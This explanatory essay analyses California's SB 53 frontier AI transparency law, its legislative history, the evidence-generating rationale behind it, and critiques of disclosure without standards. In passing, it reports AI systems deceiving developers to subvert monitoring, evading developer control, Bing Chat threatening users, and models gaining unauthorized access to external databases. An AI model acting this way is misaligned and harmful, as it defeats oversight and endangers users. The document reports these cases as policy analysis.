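# Disclosure as Evidence: The Rationale for Transparency-Based Regulation of Frontier AI

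## What SB 53 requires developers to disclose, and how it came about

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law governing companies that train frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. It relies mainly on disclosure, requiring companies above certain thresholds to publish how they assess and manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, making it the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

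SB 53 does not set a level of safety that models must reach, and people disagree about whether that is wise. Its defenders argue that lawmakers know too little to write good safety rules, that companies hold most of the missing information, and that companies risk their reputations when their conduct is public. Some critics respond that companies free to choose their own measures will publish generalities or flattering results. Others think the law already requires too much. Much of this disagreement depends on the details of the statute and on what an earlier bill would have done.

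### From SB 1047 to SB 53

That earlier bill was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried in 2024. It would have regulated conduct directly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They would also have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance under standards from a new state Board of Frontier Models. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offenses.

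The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any solution to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence about what the systems can do and how they are likely to develop.

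To get that analysis, he turned to a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released the final version on June 17, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and argued for disclosure as a source of evidence, but it did not endorse any particular bill.

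Wiener already had a bill under way, SB 53, which dates from January 7, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation. The bill at first covered protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener expanded it on July 9, three weeks after the working group reported. His press release that day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes new duties to publish safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report the most serious incidents to the state. It presents these duties as turning the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law.

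Before the final vote, the legislature narrowed the July text to meet its opponents' concerns. The changes listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection include dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also include removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and making companies' assessments of risk from their own internal use of models confidential. Some accounts of the law still describe provisions from older versions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful comparison with SB 1047, says the law protects contractors.

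Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after his veto. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the law "moves us towards" the principles of their report. SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, the kind of threshold Newsom had criticized in his veto message, but it places a different burden on the companies above that threshold than the vetoed bill did. The main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following later, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

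### Which companies, and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

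Nearly everything the law asks for concerns "catastrophic risk," and the term is narrower than it sounds. It has two parts, and a risk must meet both. The first is scale: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The second is the model's role in that incident. It must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
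- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable, and the developer's activity must contribute to it materially. An attack that does $2 billion of damage would seem to fall outside the definition if a hacker steered the model through it step by step, because a human was supervising. The law also excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in share value.

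### The five channels

SB 53 provides five routes for disclosing information. Two are public, and the other three are confidential and lead to officials or to people inside the company. In the table, OES is the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency.

| Channel | Who discloses | What | When | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, under ten headings | Standing document; review at least once a year; material changes go online within 30 days, with a justification | Everyone, on the company's website | Yes, minus redactions |
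| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must include more | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments and their results | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Everyone, on the company's website | Yes, minus redactions |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | OES | No |
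| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may report too | Date, short description, why the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | OES; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | No; from 2027 the legislature and governor get an anonymized yearly summary |
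| Whistleblower report | Employees whose job covers the risk of critical safety incidents, if they choose to | Signs of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law | At any time | Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the issue | No; from 2027 the legislature and governor get an anonymized yearly summary |

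The main disclosure SB 53 requires is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must describe its approach to ten matters. It must describe the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, how it reviews those safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover which national and international standards the developer draws on, how it updates the framework, how it responds to incidents, and how its internal governance ensures that these processes are followed. Finally, the developer must explain how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering, and how it addresses risk from its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around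 the company's oversight.

A large developer must publish its framework and also "implement" and "comply with" it. This requirement goes beyond disclosure because it lets the state hold the company to the practices it publicly describes. The company may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the changes.

The transparency report covers a single model rather than a company's general approach, which the framework describes. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must provide only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. These items don't bear directly on catastrophic risk, but a large developer must also summarize its assessments of that risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under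 its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish alongside a new model.

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months, to write code or do research, without publishing a transparency report on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this gap important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The internal-use summaries are meant to fill the gap, but only the state receives them. Large developers submit them through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes, and the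 agency must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public can read in the framework how a company says it handles internal risk, but not what the company found. The statute requires a summary of "any assessment," so what the state receives depends on what the company has chosen to assess.

Incident reports go through the same portal. The law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

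- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

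The first three kinds all require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt, the theft would not by itself be reportable. This is because late amendments narrowed several categories to events that end in harm. Only the fourth kind can cover a near miss, and it has two qualifications.

OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. OES or the Attorney General can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 24-hour notice does not replace the ordinary report, so a company that has alerted the police must still report to OES within 15 days.

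Unlike the other disclosures, whistleblower reports are voluntary. The law forbids frontier developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who raises a concern with reasonable cause. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report violations of law. SB 53 does not protect outside auditors or contractors hired to attack models in search of weaknesses.

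### Redaction, secrecy and penalties

A developer may redact the two public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute does not assign any agency to approve redactions.

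SB 53 gives the three confidential channels stronger protection. It exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them from state agencies by request. The California Legislature reasoned that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will not name companies.

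Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or submit a compliant document, failing to report an incident, violating its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls the question of how to count violations of a framework legally unsettled.

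The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. But a whistleblower can sue a frontier developer of any size, and a judge can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees.

### Topics without tests

Under each of the framework's ten headings, the company must describe "how" it "approaches" the subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures."

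Two companies could both address the heading on dangerous capabilities while making very different commitments. One might write that biologists will test each new model for its ability to help a novice make a pathogen, and that it will not release a model that exceeds a stated threshold. The other might write that it will run an automated quiz and have senior managers consider the score. Under this heading, each company must do only what it wrote. If the second company's model scores alarmingly well, the managers may still decide to deploy it, as long as the company summarizes the result in its transparency report. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

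The legislature seems to have been undecided about how far to standardize reporting. In the findings that open the statute and state its purpose, it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting." The operative sections standardize simple things, such as the contents of an incident report and the basic facts about a model, but they set no method, unit or format for assessments of catastrophic risk. They encourage developers to match the industry's best practice in their transparency reports but don't require it. The legislature also conceded in the findings that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care.

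In November 2026, California published recommendations for baseline standards set by the government, independent testing throughout a model's training and deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals for future legislation and are not part of SB 53.

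## The case for disclosure as a source of evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the main argument for requiring AI companies to describe their safety practices without telling them what those practices must be. It argues that California knew too little about frontier AI to regulate it well and should use policy to find out more. The report calls this "evidence-generating policy," meaning rules whose first purpose is to produce information for later decisions. It does not claim that disclosure makes a model safe.

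### The argument in order

The group spread its reasoning over several chapters. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what risks they pose.
2. On the gravest risks, the evidence available to everyone else is partial, and experts draw very different conclusions from it.
3. Acting on weak evidence can be costly, and so can waiting for strong evidence.
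4. So policy should first produce evidence, which lawmakers can then use to decide whether stricter rules are worth their cost.

The first premise is an information asymmetry in which developers know more about their models than outsiders do. The group wrote that frontier labs have "the most holistic information" about their models, but it also called developers alone "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology. These statements are compatible because a company can know more about its model than any outsider and still not know enough. Its disclosures can't include results from tests it hasn't run.

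The group's own evidence illustrates the premise. Its case that risks had grown since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 relied heavily on what companies had published about their own models. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk levels as "Medium" for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need the safeguards reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks.

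No California law required any of this, and a mandate is harder to justify if developers already publish alarming findings voluntarily. But they do so unevenly, and they might stop. In 2024, developers averaged 31 percent for transparency about how they reduce risks, according to an index of their openness that the group cited. In a letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September 2025, Anthropic warned that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

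For the second premise, the group drew on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's 96 experts found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual abuse imagery, biased or unreliable outputs, and privacy violations. They found unclear but growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale disruption of work, and loss of control over AI systems. Some experts thought these latter harms were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. SB 53 deals almost entirely with risks from the second list.

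The working group thought policymakers could have evidence of such harms before they occurred. It counted modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence too, and pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The group therefore differs from people who would regulate only harms that have already happened.

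The third premise is the "evidence dilemma," a term the group took from Bengio's report. Early measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jump. The group used the early internet to illustrate the danger of waiting. Researchers were warning about computer security in the 1970s, when the design would have been relatively easy to change. In 1988 a graduate student's self-replicating program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and by the time the internet became a commercial network, the weaknesses were built into its basic design.

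The group offered no comparable case of a government that regulated too early and regretted it, so it supported that side of the dilemma only with an argument, without the historical evidence it had for the other side. Some commenters on the draft complained that its cases generally left out policy failures.

The three premises support the conclusion only if disclosure does little harm and the information is accurate, arrives in time and influences a decision. The group argued that companies could reveal a good deal more at "minimal, if any, cost" to security, trade secrets or innovation, because they already produce much of the information for their own use and the industry's norms are immature. Whether the information would be accurate and useful depended on conditions that the group attached to its recommendation.

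### What tobacco and oil companies knew

The group used two industries to show what can happen when companies know about a danger and can keep what they know to themselves.

By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' internal research confirmed the harm, but in public the companies emphasized uncertainty and supported research organizations that would call for more studies. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964, but the first federal regulation, two years later, required only a single line on each pack warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." Companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. It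 took decades of lawsuits to reveal what the companies had known. In 1998 the four largest settled with state and territorial attorneys general, who estimated that the companies would pay $200 billion to $240 billion over the following 25 years.

The group concluded that private knowledge let the companies distort public understanding and delay regulation, and that secrecy eventually seriously harmed the companies too. But the tobacco case supports disclosure less strongly than these lessons suggest. The Surgeon General had made the most important fact public by 1964, and lawmakers still required only a one-line warning. Earlier access to the companies' files might have produced a stronger warning, but weak evidence was only part of the problem. The group acknowledged that transparency alone is insufficient because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.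 The case supports independent verification at least as much as it supports disclosure.

The fossil-fuel case is similar. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and described a 25 percent increase in carbon dioxide concentration by 2000 as realistic. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled the path of global warming with a reported accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. An engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt." Six months later, in 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil-fuel use.

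The group wanted this example to show that a projection of future harm can be good evidence before the harm occurs, and that outside assessment might have given governments a reason to act sooner. The first point applies only partly to AI. Climate scientists had physical theory and measurements, and academics were reaching the same projections as the companies. The group noted that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so an AI company's honest forecast of its own model's dangers may still be wrong.

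The group said it did not mean its comparisons with tobacco and oil companies to suggest that AI companies share their motives or that AI will follow the same course. Many AI developers had themselves called for transparency, and many had published safety frameworks. Some commenters on the draft thought these differences undermined the comparison. The group kept the cases but added that it was too early to tell whether the companies' public declarations came with real accountability.

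The way the group chose its cases is a bigger limitation. It looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and in both industries the hidden danger turned out to be real. Such cases show that secrecy can be disastrous, but not how often a company's private research would reveal a danger that outsiders had missed. A lawmaker would need to know that to estimate the value of compulsory disclosure.

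The group also briefly cited pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked. All three regulate conduct. Agencies evaluate a pesticide's toxicity, California's building code caps the height of a stair at 7.5 inches, and carmakers have had to install seat belts since 1968. The group used these examples to show that safety rules need not stifle an industry. The examples support that point, but they also suggest that disclosure is a stage on the way to substantive standards, at least where regulators eventually learn what a good standard would be.

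### Who would use the information

According to the group, disclosure helps a government in three ways. An agency that buys an AI system needs information about it to do due diligence. Legislators who know how developers manage risk can judge whether further rules are necessary. Officials who enforce existing rules can focus their limited resources on the companies whose conduct looks most worrying. Only the benefit to legislators depends on the evidence dilemma, because buyers and enforcers would want the information even if lawmakers already knew which rules to write.

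A company could serve all three purposes by reporting privately to the state, but the group generally preferred publication. Citizens, journalists, academics and civil society organizations are often the first to identify technological harms, while governments have few people to look for them. Publication also lets outsiders challenge an agency that ignores a warning. The group made an exception for specific vulnerabilities, which companies should disclose carefully, giving advance notice to those who can fix them. It also allowed companies to give commercially sensitive information to the government alone, if the government can keep it secure.

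The group expected publication to change companies' behavior as well as inform the government. It argued that when companies' safety measures and risk assessments are "publicly disclosed and verified," departures from best practice become apparent and can attract scrutiny. It expected this to give companies a stronger incentive to adopt best practices, so that they compete in a "race to the top" in safety instead of a possible race to the bottom. The group also expected companies with good, verified practices to face less risk from lawsuits.

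The group argued that transparency "coupled with third-party verification" makes companies compete on safety, but people often leave out verification when they repeat the claim. Without it, a company could compete by describing its practices more attractively. The group did not test whether customers, investors or voters respond to safety disclosures in the way this argument requires.

### Where the idea came from

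The idea of evidence-generating policy predates the working group. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, one of the group's two lead writers, and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk. They proposed four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions in society. A related article, "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy," appeared in *Science* in 2025. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites it with Bommasani as first author and the working group's three leaders, Chayes, Cuéllar and Li, among the co-authors.

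Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied sharply to the 2024 article in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accepted that evidence is indispensable but argued that demanding too much of it before regulating makes it harder to obtain. Their main reason was that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on unprecedented accidents until they happen. Industry also employs or funds many of the researchers.

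Microsoft's Bing Chat has been cited as an example of selective disclosure. Soon after its launch in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong, although a report would have helped other researchers. An episode like this would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the chatbot was not deceiving Microsoft to escape its controls.

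Casper and colleagues also pointed out that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They invited readers to guess which of three quotations concerned tobacco, which climate change and which SB 1047. They cited Newsom's veto message as a recent example of the demand for evidence, but cautioned against treating everyone who makes that demand as one camp or reading too much into isolated quotations. They called Bommasani's milestones easy to agree with but "unworkably vague," and objected that five of the seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included Li and Percy Liang, who was later a senior adviser to the working group. A general note about unlisted affiliations was added to the article in October 2024, but it did not say what they were.

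Despite these objections, the two sides could support some of the same laws. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance about AI's risks is itself a reason to regulate, and that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate those risks. They listed 15 objectives for what they called "evidence-seeking" policy. The working group accepted much of this. It kept Bommasani's emphasis on evidence but recommended that the state start creating the means to gather it. The two sides still differ on what happens next. A lawmaker who wants strong proof before any costly rule could use disclosure as a reason to postpone that rule indefinitely, which is the misuse that Casper and colleagues feared.

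### The rationale a year after the law

SB 53's supporters described the law in these terms. Two weeks after Newsom signed it, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented it in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures." Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was the working group's other lead writer.

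He returned to the subject on November 10, 2026, as lead writer of a much longer Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* starts from the same dilemma and adds the worry that an early response may entrench ineffective policies. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma and calls it a "critical first step" that should not be the last.

But the facts behind the argument changed. In 2025, the working group described AI-enabled hacking as a risk with unclear but growing evidence. By late 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that formerly hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns," and that models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. For cyber risks at least, this weakens the second premise, because lawmakers have less reason to gather more evidence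 before deciding how to respond to a danger that is already well documented. They may still need evidence about which safeguards work, but that is different from evidence that a danger exists.

The restatement also makes the law sound stronger than it is. Singer and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims about their risks and safeguards. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue over false statements and broken commitments, but it doesn't require audits or set up a program of government testing or inspection.

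Six of the report's thirteen authors listed Carnegie as their affiliation, and the others included researchers at UC Berkeley, the Ada Lovelace Institute and GovAI, a research organization. One author, Cuéllar, had co-led the working group. He did the work at Carnegie and has since moved to Anthropic, a developer that supported SB 53. Michael Chen, who contributed while at the University of Oxford, now works at OES, the agency that receives companies' confidential reports. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its reasoning wrong. But it is a restatement by people closely involved in the original, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

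### When disclosure first is the better bet

A simple calculation makes the structure of the argument easier to see. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a new class of models has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and would do harm worth 100 if it is and nobody restrains it. A strict safety rule would prevent all of that harm but would impose losses of 15, including the benefits lost when useful models arrive late or never. A disclosure rule would impose losses of 1. It would prevent no harm by itself, but the government could impose the strict rule if disclosure revealed a danger.

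Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100, or 20, and imposing the strict rule immediately costs 15. If disclosure works perfectly, starting with disclosure is much better than either. Its expected cost is 4, because disclosure always costs 1 and there is a 20 percent chance that the government also imposes the strict rule, at a cost of 15.

Now suppose that disclosure sometimes fails. Let *m* be the share of dangers that companies don't report or that the government doesn't act on. In those cases, society suffers the full harm of 100. The expected cost of starting with disclosure becomes:

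1 + 0.2 × [(1 − *m*) × 15 + *m* × 100] = 4 + 17*m*

This is less than the strict rule's total of 15 only when *m* is below 11/17, or about 65 percent. If disclosure misses half of all dangers, its total is 12.5, which is still better than the strict rule. If it misses 80 percent, its total is 17.6, which is worse than the strict rule but still better than doing nothing.

That generous margin for error helps explain why disclosure appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. But the margin depends on favorable assumptions. The example assumes that a misleading disclosure never leads the government to impose the strict rule on safe models, and that no harm occurs while the government waits for information and writes the rule.

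The second assumption matters more for frontier AI. If a quarter of the harm from each reported danger happens before the strict rule takes effect, the expected cost rises to 9 + 12*m*, and disclosure must catch more than half of all dangers to beat the strict rule. If more than 55 percent of the harm happens during the wait, starting with disclosure is worse than the strict rule even when companies report everything and the government always responds.

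If the possible harm is 1,000 instead of 100 and the other original assumptions hold, disclosure beats the strict rule only when it misses fewer than about 6 percent of dangers. People who fear the worst outcomes therefore have a reason to demand much more reliable disclosure or to skip to strict rules. People who think a strict rule would cost far more than 15 have a reason to accept less reliable disclosure. The argument for disclosure can't settle that disagreement, but it identifies *m*, the share of dangers that disclosure misses, as a quantity both sides should want to estimate and reduce.

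### The group's conditions and SB 53

The working group knew that disclosure could fail in these ways. It discussed the criticism that governments engage in "transparency washing," pursuing disclosure without achieving substantive change. It also attached several conditions to its recommendation, and SB 53 adopted some of those conditions only in part.

| Condition | What the working group wanted | What SB 53 provides |
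|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Policymakers set clear standards for what companies publish | Required topics, but no common method, measure or format for assessing catastrophic risk |
| Third-party evaluation | Independent experts assess risks and check companies' claims | Large developers must describe their use of outside assessors, but they don't have to use any |
| Researcher protection | A legal safe harbor for people who test models in the public interest | No safe harbor |
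| A plan for using disclosures | A concrete plan for analyzing the information and basing decisions on it | Yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, and yearly advice on the law's definitions, but no duty on any agency to analyze companies' frameworks |

The missing safe harbor matters because developers control access to their models. According to the working group, companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. The working group compared the safe harbor it envisioned to the one cybersecurity testers already have.

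SB 53 followed the group more closely in other areas. It combines mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from the public, as the group recommended. Its whistleblower provisions cover some serious dangers that don't involve breaking a law, as the group suggested. In July 2025 the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and several allied organizations cited these features to argue that SB 53 put the report's principles into practice.

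The history of the audit requirement shows how the gap on verification opened. The July 8, 2025, version of the bill did not require audits. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection identified audits as a key element of the working group's report that the bill had not addressed. The committee wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

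The requirement lasted less than two months and was dropped by September, in one of the late concessions to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the provision had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

Even that audit would have met the group's condition only partly. The auditor would have checked whether a company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The amendment did not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether the company's chosen safeguards were adequate, so a company could have passed by following a weak protocol.

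The bill also lost other provisions that same summer that would have produced better evidence. The July version required companies to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail" and to state how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. A company that hired an outside evaluator would have had to disclose how much access the evaluator received, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits the company had placed on the work. The working group had said the public needs similar details to interpret outside tests. The enacted law requires companies to disclose only the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

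The July amendments would also have required a company to notify the state the first time one of its models crossed a danger threshold the company had set. That would have warned officials before anyone was harmed. Under the enacted law, they may not learn of this until the company's next internal-use summary or the model's transparency report.

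## The case that disclosure without standards fails

Many critics of SB 53 accept most of the argument for disclosure. They object that the law has no disclosure standard for catastrophic risk, meaning an external rule on what a company must measure and report, and in what form. They say the resulting reports can't be compared, contain little information, and favor the developer. These complaints have different causes, so resolving one wouldn't necessarily resolve the others. For example, detailed and honest reports from two companies may still be impossible to compare, and reports that are comparable across the industry may still all favor the developers.

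### Reports that readers can't compare

The legislature passed SB 53 partly because developers' reporting was inconsistent. In its findings, it called for "standardized, and objective" reporting and said that not all developers' voluntary reporting was "consistent and sufficient." But under the operative text, which AGORA reproduces, each large developer still sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and chooses its own assessments.

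The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, wrote in its 2025 comments on the working group's draft report that companies use different technical methods to assess the same capability, so researchers and policymakers struggle to compare them. CDT was writing about voluntary commitments and saw their inconsistency as a reason for regulators to act. SB 53 made reporting compulsory but did not standardize the methods, so the criticism still applies.

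Suppose one company reports that novices using its model completed 40 percent more steps of a laboratory procedure than novices using only the internet. Another reports that its model scored 62 percent on a virology quiz, below the company's threshold of 70. Both reports might be accurate, but a reader can't tell from them which model is more dangerous. The companies may not agree on a common test by themselves. A company that expects to do badly in a comparison has a reason to avoid one, and competitors that expect to do well can't make it take part.

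Readers can also have trouble seeing how a company's framework has changed over time. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list those changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through revisions of seven developers' frameworks. In eight revisions that came with an explanation, 64 percent of the material changes could not be fully identified from the company's explanation. The figure was 30 percent when Zhu gave credit for explanations that named only the general kind of commitment affected. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and no second person repeated it independently. A determined reader can instead compare the old and new texts, if both are available. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its compliance framework but has withdrawn three earlier versions,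 so readers cannot check the list against them.

A common format wouldn't guarantee comparability. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) discusses the Clery Act, a federal law that requires about 6,600 US colleges to publish crime statistics. Its counting rules are detailed. For example, colleges must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident. One expert who audited campuses said she had never found one that complied completely. The reports also give total crimes, not rates, so a large campus can look more dangerous than a small one because it has more students.

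### Why vague promises are cheaper

Because the state can penalize a large developer for violating its own framework, a precise promise is riskier than a vague one.

A company could commit to having 20 biologists test every new model for 200 hours before release, or it could commit to "appropriate expert testing." Either would address the required topic. If a rival's launch forces a rush and only 12 biologists are free, a company that made the specific commitment must delay the release, revise its framework or break the law, while one that made the vague commitment can go ahead. Unless customers, investors or someone else rewards precision, the company's lawyers have good reason to recommend the vague version. If every company gets the same advice, the result is boilerplate, text so general that it would be equally true of most of them.

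When companies choose the wording of their disclosures, they can make themselves look good. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite US health plans that had to disclose how they paid their doctors. Almost none mentioned that financial incentives might worsen doctors' behavior. More often, the plans presented the incentives as rewards for better care.

A disclosure can also be uninformative because it lists every possible risk. Doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider ask which of aspirin's more than two dozen side effects that includes. European law requires leaflets in medicine packages to list side effects, but in one study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 40 percent of the leaflets did not indicate how likely any side effect was. An AI developer worried about leaving something out could likewise name every conceivable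 danger without indicating which ones its model makes more likely.

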